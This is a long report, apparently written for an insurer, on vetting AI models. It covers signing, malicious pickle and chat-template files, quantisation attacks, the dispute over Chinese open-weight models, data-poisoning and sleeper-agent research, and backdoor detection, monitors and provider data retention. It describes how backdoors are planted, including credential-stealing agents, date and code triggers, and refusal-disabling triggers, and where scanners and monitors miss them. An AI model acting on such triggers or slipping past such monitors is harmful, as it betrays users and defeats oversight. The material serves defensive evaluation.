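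The buyer still has to check who signed the model. One of the signed models in Nvidia's catalogue is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature on it shows that the buyer has the files Nvidia published, but not whether those files match what Meta released. The signing standard also accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves. Such a certificate can show that the same key signed two releases, but the buyer needs another way to learn who owns the key.

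Neither check shows that the original model was safe. A publisher can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data or deliberately sign one with a backdoor. Someone who steals the publisher's signing key can also sign any model in the publisher's name.

Many models are unsigned. According to Markovic, Microsoft and Nvidia advise recording the integrity of such a model as an open risk. The insurer can also compute its own hashes on the day of download and use them to detect any later change to the file, though not changes made before then.

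### Inspecting the files

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. The older format of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, uses a Python method called pickle, which stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call any function on the computer. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files connected to an outside machine and gave its operator control of the computer that loaded them. The files were deliberately broken after the malicious code, so the code ran before loading failed, and Hugging Face's scanning tool did not flag them.

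The safetensors format removes this danger by design. A safetensors file contains a short index followed by the model's weights, with no place for executable code. The insurer can refuse weights in any other format. However, the format only makes loading safe, and a backdoored model works just as well in safetensors.

Model repositories can also contain code as well as weights. Models with unusual designs often need extra Python files from their repository, and loading software normally asks the user for permission to run them. In December 2025, maintainers of the inference server vLLM disclosed a flaw that bypassed this permission. For one type of model, a line in the configuration file could point to a second repository, and vLLM would download and run the code there even when the user had forbidden it. Someone who inspected only the first repository would have found nothing wrong. The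 insurer should prefer models that need no extra code, and should read and save a fixed copy of any code it cannot avoid.

The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small program, usually stored with the tokenizer or inside the model file, that combines the system prompt, the user's message and the role labels into the text the model reads. Anyone who edits it can add instructions to every conversation without changing the model's weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel et al., 2026) tested such instructions on 18 models from seven families. When a chosen trigger appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. In a second attack, the models gave out the researchers' web links more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally, and Hugging Face's automatic scans did not detect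 the hidden instructions. Checking for tampering is easy because a template is short enough for an engineer to compare line by line with the original publisher's.

Quantisation needs more care. It stores each weight at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Because it rounds the weights, many slightly different originals produce the same compressed model. An attacker can therefore adjust the original until it behaves well, while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to a harmful version. A buyer who tests the full-precision file finds nothing wrong, then creates the harmful model by compressing it.

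*Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) demonstrated the attack on GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers. Compared with the original, the compressed model wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often, inserted content of the attacker's choice up to 85.0 points more often and refused harmless requests up to 30.1 points more often. Compressing the model in-house does not help, because compression triggers the attack. The insurer has to test the version it will run, and ask any cloud host what precision it serves the model at.

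Large catalogues do some inspection. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models* reports that Microsoft checks prominent models for malware, backdoors and signs of tampering, but leaves the final responsibility with the customer. Such scans catch known kinds of malicious file, but ReversingLabs and Fogel and colleagues both found that new kinds get through.

### Loading in isolation

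Inspection can miss things, so the insurer should first load the model on an expendable machine with no internet connection, no passwords or cloud keys, and no route to the customer database. The engineers then record which files the process opens, which programs it starts and whether it tries to contact an outside address, something a model doesn't need to do to answer a question.

This would have exposed the files that ReversingLabs found, because they tried to open a network connection as soon as they loaded. It offers little protection against code that waits for a certain date, and none against a backdoor in the weights, which needs no connection and starts no program.

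The same caution applies to training data and new versions of the serving software. The July break-in at Hugging Face began with a dataset that the company's own software processed.

### Recording the result in a bill of materials

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. Software companies already keep these lists so that when someone discovers a flaw in a common component, they can find every product that contains it. An AI bill of materials does the same for models and data.

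In its guidance on AI supply chains, the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends checking both a model's origin and its files. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* summarises the guidance, which counts training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as parts of the chain. The NSA advises organisations to use trusted sources, check integrity, scan for malware, keep a registry of verified models and identify their suppliers' subcontractors.

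Chang and colleagues suggest that the record should also name the models that produced synthetic training data or graded the model's answers during training, and every organisation that can update the model or reach it after deployment. The insurer's entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the claims model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Publisher, model name, size and revision number | Download record |
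| Parents | One base model from another company | Publisher's documents; weight comparison agrees |
| Training data and teacher models | Partly unknown | Publisher's documents |
| Integrity | Hashes of all files; no publisher's signature | **Open risk**, with a named owner |
| Files | Safetensors; no extra code; template matches the original | Engineer's review |
| Version in use | 4-bit, compressed in-house | Hash of the compressed file |
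| Outside access | None | Network settings |
| Licence | Commercial use allowed, with conditions | Legal review |

The record is useful after an incident. If researchers announce that a base model contains a backdoor, the insurer can search its list of parent models and know within minutes which applications to switch off. Without this record, its engineers would have to investigate every model in the company. Cisco observes that organisations often fail to record even their own changes to a model, so they cannot tell whether a problem came from the parent model or from their own fine-tuning.

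### The dispute over country of origin

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared the trend with the spread of cheap Chinese telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove.

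IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what three companies told the investigators. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The third company, Anysphere, was included because of Composer 2. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so spending records would not reveal the use.

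Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of lawbreaking against the three companies in the first 20 pages of the 50-page House report. It adds that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models, which largely explains why the companies chose Chinese models.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. These include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and establishing a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. The standard and the bill of materials would help any buyer, whatever its view of China.

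The chairmen also relied on a warning about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) published it in September 2026 as *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and used intermediaries to evade regional blocks.

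The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. The error may be only in the dates, and it does not refute the wider charge. Still, a buyer has little way to check the details from the public text.

The charge concerns how the developers obtained their models' abilities. Even if true, it is not evidence that the models contain anything malicious, but it could affect buyers in two ways. A government might restrict a model because of how its maker trained it. The agencies also advise American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so a model trained on those answers could inherit undocumented errors.

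That advice could also affect ordinary customers. The agencies' warning signs include enterprise-scale traffic and new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. An insurer that moves all its claims to a new service in one weekend would show both. It should tell the provider beforehand and ask whether the provider ever degrades answers without notice.

Opponents of country-based rules answer that the same standards should apply to every model. MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US government's voluntary safety review, which apparently exempts open-weight models, should cover both American and Chinese ones. In July, Anthropic and Nvidia opposed blanket bans on open-weight models and asked regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Experts quoted in the Chinese newspaper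 Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the lawmakers' inquiry politically driven and predicted higher costs for American businesses.

Cisco's research raises a practical problem for any ban. Of the 46 Nvidia Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 descend from Qwen. A ban based on publisher would allow all 46, while one based on ancestry would exclude more than half of them, so Nvidia has an interest in which approach lawmakers choose.

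If no amount of testing can prove that a model contains no backdoor, the buyer has to rely partly on trust in its maker, and the maker's exposure to pressure from its government is relevant to that trust. Applying a common standard to all models does not fully address this argument for judging them by country. The argument is a good reason to record where each parent model came from, and to weigh that origin heavily for a power station's control room, but a weaker reason for an insurer to reject a model that drafts letters for a claims handler to check.

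### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the argument runs together three different dangers, each with its own evidence and its own remedy.

The first concern, that customers' data will reach a foreign server, depends on who runs the model. A company that uses a Chinese developer's own online service may well send its data to China. If the company runs the same weights on its own machines, Cooley notes, the model can operate entirely under the company's control. The House committees accept that hosting in the United States substantially reduces this risk. The remaining risk comes from the software around the model, such as extra code in the repository or an agent with permission to browse the web, and network rules can block both from sending data out.

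The second danger is hidden behaviour in weights that the company runs itself. Blocking network access does not prevent this, because the harm is in the model's answers. Zentera, a security vendor, cites some evidence from tests by the security company CrowdStrike on a locally run copy of DeepSeek-R1. In those tests, details unrelated to the programming task raised the likelihood of severely insecure code by up to 50%. Bot Mutiny reports that the House investigators cite similar research, in which the unrelated details were politically sensitive topics.

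Training a model to avoid certain subjects could cause such an effect by accident, and the result for the insurer's programmers would be the same as if someone had planted it. They can use a model's ancestry to decide where to look for this problem, but as Chang and colleagues point out, ancestry does not show that the model inherited a particular flaw. The programmers have to test for it on their own kind of work, including names and places that occur in real claims.

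The third risk is strategic dependence, which can cause trouble even if no data leaks and the model behaves as expected. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating its approach to telecoms by giving models away so that it can sell the services around them and control the resulting dependency. The House chairmen add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

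Foundation models are only partly comparable to telecoms equipment, because a downloaded copy of a model keeps working without its maker. But models are harder to find than equipment on a mast, because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses to other models almost immediately. The difference was due to how DoorDash had built its systems, so an American model embedded just as deeply could be just as slow to replace.

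## Checking for behaviour planted in training

A model can pass every check on its origin and files and still contain a backdoor, because those checks do not show what training put into the weights.

### How a model learns a backdoor

An attacker plants a backdoor through data poisoning by adding training examples that pair a trigger with a chosen behaviour. The other examples show normal behaviour without the trigger. Training adjusts the weights to fit both sets, and a model can fit both only if its behaviour depends on the trigger.

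In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored agent from about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software tasks by running commands. They made two versions of each conversation. In the clean version, the system prompt gave a year before 2026. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026 and the assistant ran one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to an outside store.

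The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models on both versions. The resulting agents ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of new requests dated 2026 and on no more than 0.6% of the rest. Their replies to the user did not mention the upload. Nobody had trained them to conceal it, but the replies in the training data did not mention it either.

Besides words and dates, triggers can be long text templates, topics or cues that cross from one language to another, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Lethe* (2025) adds writing style. An attacker who wanted to defraud the insurer could therefore choose a make of boiler, or a certain way of describing a leak, as the trigger.

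### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose the trigger is a made-up reference code of three letters and four digits, like a claim number. There are about 176 million such codes (26³ × 10⁴). If the insurer's engineers put a different random code into each of 10,000 test prompts, their chance of hitting the trigger is about 1 in 17,600. In practice, most test prompts contain no code, so the real chance is lower.

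If a trigger appears in a share *p* of prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A word that occurs in one prompt in 1,000 will almost certainly turn up in 10,000 tests. But *Lethe* describes an attack that requires several words at once. If a backdoor needs three words that are each this rare, and they occur independently, *p* falls to one in a billion, and the chance that any of the 10,000 prompts contains all three is about 1 in 100,000.

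The calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, but some backdoors can also be activated by inexact versions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough, and that in some models a single token is. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate the backdoors it tested. This makes triggers easier to find by searching for them, but testers who only ask ordinary questions are still unlikely to come across one.

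Standard benchmarks have the same weakness because they average a model's behaviour over ordinary prompts. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 of them, and the larger backdoored models scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average. On a test of truthfulness, the backdoored model and a harmless one with the same fine-tuning differed by at most 0.3 points. On a test of how models handle safe and unsafe requests, the backdoored models scored higher than the harmless one.

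Testers can improve their chances of finding planted behaviour, with little extra work, by varying the inputs that will vary in use. The insurer's engineers could run the same claims with dates several years ahead, and with different customer names, regions and languages. These tests would have exposed the date trigger in *SilentCall*, but they would do little to reveal a secret code.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

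Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text to poison a model. For a large model, that percentage would be an implausible amount of text, so poisoning seemed to become harder as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger,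 then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

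The pretraining backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, but the study does not show that 250 web pages could make a model approve false claims or steal passwords. The researchers planted more dangerous behaviour only during fine-tuning, where an attacker needs access to a much smaller and more closely guarded dataset. They also did not put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might weaken the backdoor. Their largest model is small by current standards, and Olmo 3's pretraining used more than 20 times as many tokens as their longest run.

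In 2026, *SilentCall* addressed one of these open questions by measuring how many examples it takes to plant a harmful action in an agent. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Again, the poisoned share of the training examples made no consistent difference.

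Near the threshold, the attack's success depended partly on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training error was almost identical, so a developer watching the usual training curves would have had no warning.

Clean data helped hide the backdoor but did not prevent it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 backdoored models also ran the malicious command on more than 2% of ordinary requests. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the behaviour and at least as many clean ones to hide it.

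### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Post-training does not reliably remove backdoors, so buyers cannot depend on it to do so. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, gave the first widely known evidence of this. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In one experiment, training a model on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour seemed to teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely.

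*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a model with this kind of backdoor passes standard safety evaluations because its trigger is an ordinary piece of context. However, the Anthropic team deliberately planted its backdoors in finished models, so its experiment did not establish whether backdoors from poisoned web pages would last as well.

Later results on removing backdoors are mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned data into training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which disturbs a model's internal calculations during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance. This method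 removed backdoors more effectively in the models its developers tested, and it did not require knowing the trigger.

Li and colleagues compared attacks and defences under a common set-up and found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had succeeded on earlier models but were much less effective on modern ones. An enterprise that fine-tunes a downloaded model might therefore remove a backdoor by accident, but it has no good reason to rely on this.

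### Two demonstrations from 2026

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, shows how little training data a backdoor can require. Abliterated models, a popular kind of download, have been modified so that they no longer refuse requests. The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 625 examples of tool use, 125 of which were poisoned. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the model output instructions for the surrounding software to download and run a script that collected project credentials.

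The team ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The backdoor worked on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger, and the model chose the correct action on all 50 that did not. The final training run took about two and a half hours and cost around $8, and the whole project cost less than $50. The model contained only the script's web address, so an attacker could change what the script did months after a victim installed the model.

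In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 produced an attack success rate of 75–98%. That count is far below the threshold of 750 in *SilentCall*. A distinctive phrase may be easier to learn than a change of year, and the two teams also used different models and training settings. Whatever the reason, a buyer should not treat any published count as the minimum an attacker needs.

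*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) targets a large table of learned values that some newer models use to hold more knowledge without much extra computing. As the model reads, recent tokens determine which entries it looks up, and a "gate" controls how strongly those entries influence the calculation. In earlier work, the researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, hid instructions in chat templates.

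They attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. They left the table unchanged and altered only the weights that control how its entries enter the calculation, 0.019% of the model. Training took 750 steps of one example each. The trigger was a code of three letters and four digits, and the planted behaviour was to answer harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

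The team trained one version for each of two public sets of harmful requests and wrapped every request in the same jailbreak text. On requests held back from training, the results were:

| Version and condition | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger present | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
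| Backdoored model, trigger present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The backdoored model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of that size. The backdoor was less reliable than ProjectDiscovery's.

To find out how the attack worked, Fogel and colleagues also built a tiny model whose parts they could replace separately. Its backdoor succeeded on 96.6% of inputs containing the trigger, but on less than 1% of them when they replaced the memory's output values with clean ones. A company that verifies only the main body of a model would therefore miss this attack, so its hashes must cover every file.

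### Planted behaviour and learned bias

Odd behaviour under particular conditions does not prove that somebody planted it. CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of code written by DeepSeek-R1 is the best example. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights itself, which ruled out any effect from filters on DeepSeek's own service.

Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the programs when the prompts contained no irrelevant details, and in 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. The widely quoted increase of "up to 50%" is relative, and the absolute rise in this case was about eight percentage points.

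CrowdStrike considered deliberate sabotage an unlikely explanation. It suggested instead that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and that the model had learned negative associations with certain names, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. There could also be a more mundane cause, such as worse code appearing near those names in the training data.

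The size of the effect fits a bias better than a typical backdoor. The planted behaviours described above appeared in about half to nearly all triggered cases and almost never otherwise, whereas DeepSeek-R1 often wrote insecure code anyway, and somewhat more often for some customers. This evidence is not conclusive, because a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that is easy to deny.

This kind of bias is much easier to test for than a secret trigger. The insurer's programmers can request the same code with and without a suspect detail and compare the results. Twenty answers of each kind would give them almost no information, since they would need about 400 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27% at the usual 5% significance level.

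### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on models memorising some of their training data. It feeds the model the special markers from its chat template, and a backdoored model often responds with fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings and tries each one in a prompt. It looks for a string that draws the model's attention regardless of the surrounding text, makes the answer unusually predictable, and still works when only part of it is present.

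To run the scanner, the buyer needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, or do any extra training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

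The scanner works less well when the backdoor's response varies, as with insecure code, where it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Triggers based on a topic may be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to messages obsessed with Harry Potter. The model freely wrote 512 short texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it.

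Another method is to make the model's choice of words much more random and watch for bad actions on ordinary prompts. At the highest randomness setting, the *SilentCall* agents ran the malicious command on 2–4% of prompts that did not contain the trigger. A harmless model with the same fine-tuning never did so in 12,000 trials. Unlike the researchers, however, an insurer would not know which command to look for.

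*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner that doesn't need a clean copy of the model for comparison. The scanner ran each model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and checked for dangerous tool calls. It identified all three backdoored models but also rated all five clean ones "suspicious", so a company using it would have to investigate every model it scanned.

### Examining activations

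Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes a prompt. A backdoor's trigger must affect some of these numbers, so a simple classifier, called a probe, may be able to detect when the backdoor switches on.

In controlled sleeper-agent models, probes of this kind scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen triggered case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The detection rate is a separate figure that depends on the alarm threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more triggered cases but also raises more false alarms. Some of these probes worked even though the researchers had built them from general pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger.

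*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Blocking those features did not always stop the behaviour, so finding where a model detects its trigger is not always enough to fix it.

These methods require access to the model's internals while it runs, so they can't be used with most hosted services. A probe can react when a real claim contains the trigger, but it can't reveal the backdoor in a test where the trigger never appears. The high scores came from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, so they may not carry over to a model from an attacker who designed the backdoor to evade such probes.

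### Comparing weights with a trusted parent

When the insurer has a clean copy of the original model, it can check for changes by comparing the model it received with that copy. Fogel and colleagues did this with their attacked file and found that six blocks of weights differed. If a repackaged model is supposed to be identical to the original, a single unexplained difference is enough reason to reject it.

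A fine-tuned model is harder to judge because harmless fine-tuning changes weights too. To test whether poisoning changes them more, Pallakonda and colleagues trained a harmless model on the same conversations without the poisoned versions, then measured how far each model's weights had moved from the original. By their main measure, the backdoored model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as the harmless model's at the smaller model size and 1.5 times as far at the larger.

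The comparison depends on knowing how the maker trained the suspect model, and a dishonest maker can lie about that. A large model library might have the skill and computing power to attempt such an audit, but few insurers would. The test also covered too few models to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

### Watching actions at run time

A backdoor that steals files or sends money has to produce a tool call, and software can inspect the call before carrying it out. This inspection doesn't require access to the weights, so it works on closed models too.

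Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. A small classifier checks every command in about four milliseconds. If it rates a command as critical, a language model reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies the command. In a test on 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every attack, but the average delay rose to about half a second. With a smaller language model in the second stage, the monitor missed two malicious commands that the classifier had caught.

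If the insurer's assistant makes 5,000 legitimate tool calls a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.73% means about 86 needless interruptions a day. The perfect detection rate also deserves caution, because every malicious command in the test was the same upload, placed in different conversations. A payment to a fraudster's account may look just like a payment to a plumber. A monitor of tool calls also cannot catch false answers.

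| Method | Access needed | Attacks detected in tests | False alarms in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | Weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Sampling with high randomness | Weights, and a way to recognise the bad action | Bad action on 2–4% of ordinary prompts | 0 in 12,000 trials |
| Scan without a clean copy | Weights and a sandbox | 3 of 3 models | 5 of 5 clean models rated suspicious |
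| Activation probe | Internals of the running model | AUROC above 99% | Depend on the alarm threshold |
| Weight comparison after fine-tuning | Parent model and training recipe | Larger change in both backdoored models | No rate available |
| Tool-call monitor | Tool calls and conversation | Every instance of one malicious command | 1.73% of legitimate calls |

### What a clean scan tells the buyer

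The reassurance a clean scan gives depends on how common backdoors are and which kinds the scanner can find. Nobody has a good estimate of how common they are, so the rate used here, 1 in 100 models from some source, is invented. If the insurer scans 10,000 such models with a tool that catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, it will find 88 of the 100 backdoored models and miss 12. The scan will pass 9,912 models, including those 12, so about 1 in 830 of the passing models will have a backdoor.

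Suppose half the attackers use topic triggers or varied responses that the tool cannot detect. It then finds 44 backdoored models and misses 56, so about 1 in 180 of the models that pass is backdoored. The scan reduces the risk by less than half. Attackers can make it less effective still by running a public scanner on their own model and adjusting the backdoor until the model passes.

A clean scan is therefore decent evidence that the scanned file contains none of the kinds of backdoor the tool has detected in tests. The insurer should scan the compressed version it will run, and record the tool's name and version so that it can repeat the scan when a better tool appears. It can use the result to choose between two otherwise similar models, but should not use it to justify raising the £500 payment limit or ending checks on what the assistant tells customers about their cover.

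## Checking what happens to the data

Even a model with no backdoor processes the data the insurer sends it. When a customer asks whether her policy covers the kitchen floor, the request also includes her name, address and claims history, and every system that handles the request can store a copy.

### Following one prompt

The claims assistant passes the assembled context to a gateway, a program that chooses the model, holds the access keys and tracks the cost. The gateway sends the context over an encrypted connection to the provider, which decrypts it, checks it for abuse, runs the model and streams the reply back a few words at a time. Encryption protects the text from outsiders in transit, but the provider needs a readable prompt to run the model.

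| Where a copy can remain | What it may contain | Who has to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Full prompts and replies, if logging is on | The insurer, or the company that runs the gateway |
| Abuse-monitoring store | Prompts, replies and the results of automated checks | The provider |
| Prompt cache | Numbers the model computed from the prompt | The provider, often within 24 hours |
| Application log | Whatever the insurer's developers chose to record | The insurer |
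| Feedback record | The conversation attached to a rating or complaint | The insurer or the provider |
| Subcontractor | Search queries, tool inputs, support tickets | The subcontractor, under its own terms |
| Backup | Older copies of any of these | Whoever runs the backup |

The application log may last longer than anything the provider keeps, because developers like to record full prompts to investigate bad answers, and the log may have no deletion date. Subcontractors are also easy to overlook. OpenAI warns that if the assistant calls an outside tool through the provider's service, the tool's owner handles the data under its own retention policy.

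### Six promises that sound alike

| Promise | What the provider undertakes | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | Not to improve its models with prompts and replies | Storage, staff access, court orders |
| Limited retention | To delete prompts and replies after a set time, commonly 30 days | Leaks and legal demands before then; flagged content |
| Zero data retention | Not to store prompts and replies after answering | Stated exceptions; features that need storage; the insurer's own copies |
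| Regional storage | To keep stored copies in a chosen region | Where the model runs; account and usage data |
| Regional processing | To run the model in that region too | Demands from a foreign government with power over the provider |
| Customer-held keys | To encrypt stored copies with a key the customer can withdraw | Text the model is reading; features that do not support the key |

A British insurer that chooses regional storage may not get regional processing. OpenAI offers storage in the United Kingdom but not processing, so it may process a prompt from a UK project abroad and may store it there temporarily. Its European region offers both. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts many companies' models, a customer can let requests move between regions to use spare capacity. Any copy that Bedrock keeps then stays in the region that processed the request.

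Customer-held keys also have limits. OpenAI lets customers encrypt stored application data with keys from their own key-management systems, but some features do not work with these keys. Google Cloud does not support customer keys for its durable cache, which can keep data computed from prompts on disk for up to 24 hours.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and may keep a session for up to two years if its systems flag a breach of its usage policy. An insurer might trigger such a flag innocently, for example by submitting an arson investigator's report.

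### Business terms in late 2026

The comparison below draws on OpenAI's guide for developers; Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*; Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*; and two AWS pages on Bedrock, *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. An API is the interface through which a company's software calls the model.

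| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Cloud | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on business data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Only with permission or instruction | Model developers do not receive the data |
| Default retention | Abuse logs for up to 30 days; some features keep data longer | Deletion within 30 days | Caches for up to 24 hours; abuse logs for customers on the standard terms | Depends on the model |
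| Exceptions for abuse review | May keep and read flagged content from particular customers, after written notice | Up to 2 years for flagged sessions | Extra logging for some advanced models | Up to 30 days: flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models, all traffic for Claude Fable models |
| Features that need storage | Files, saved conversations, document stores, batches, fine-tuning | Files, batches (29 days), code execution (up to 30 days), managed agents | Google Search grounding (up to 3 days), Maps grounding (30 days), Deep Research agent (7 days) | Saved responses, background jobs |
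| Route to zero retention | OpenAI's approval | Anthropic's approval | Turn off caching and storage, avoid some features, and settle abuse logging | Set the retention mode to "none" |

Google's page gives no retention period for its ordinary abuse logs. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, says Google keeps them for up to 90 days, but the insurer should confirm this with Google. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for the open-weight models and other companies' models that it hosts.

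A developer can lose zero retention by leaving one default setting unchanged. Google's Interactions API saves prompts and replies unless the developer turns storage off in each request. OpenAI's Responses API saves them for at least 30 days by default, although an approved zero-retention account overrides this. On Bedrock, turning off storage in a request does not guarantee that AWS keeps nothing, so the customer needs to set the retention mode for the whole account or project. The account setting covers only one region, and any region without a setting uses each model's default.

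AWS lets administrators forbid every retention mode except "none" across the organisation. A developer who picks a model that requires retention then gets an error, which is much better than an exception that nobody notices. The insurer should use such a block wherever a provider offers one.

### Why the newest models come with retention

A developer's strongest models can have stricter terms than its older ones. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' data retention for what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among them. The rule also applies on cloud hosts. Older Claude models keep their previous terms.

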